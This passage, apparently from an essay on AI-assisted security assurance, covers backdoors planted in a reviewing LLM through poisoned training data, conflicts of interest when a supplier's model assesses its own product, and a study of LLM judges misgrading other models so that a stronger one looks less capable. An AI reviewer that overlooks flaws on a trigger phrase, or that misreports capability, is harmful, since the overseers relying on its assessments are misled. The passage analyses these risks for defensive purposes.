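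Poisoned training data is harder to detect. It could give a reviewing model a backdoor like the one in the mail filter, so that the model overlooks a certain flaw whenever a document contains a particular phrase. The company's trial with planted flaws would probably not reveal the backdoor. Conventional tools have a similar weakness. Dykstra recalls Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration that someone can hide a backdoor in a compiler, where reading a program's source code will not reveal it. A second tool from another source gives some protection if the attacker has not compromised both.

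The assessor may also come from the developer whose product it assesses. Suppose the filter's supplier offers an LLM that reviews security cases for the filter. The supplier has a commercial interest in a favourable review and controls every update to the reviewer. The filter and the reviewer may also share blind spots, even if everyone involved is honest.

Kim and colleagues found a related bias when they used LLMs to mark other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. The second error is more dangerous in an inability argument, because an older model marking a newer one's hacking tests could fail correct solutions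 and make the newer model look less capable than it is.

An outside assessor is therefore preferable, but it also needs testing, which should continue after the company approves it. Dykstra suggests introducing deliberate changes and measuring how long a system takes to detect that earlier evidence no longer applies. Auditors could alter a routing rule in a test copy of the gateway without warning the assurance team. If the tool took three weeks to flag the coverage claim, the company would know that its security case could be wrong for that long after a real change by an administrator or an attacker.
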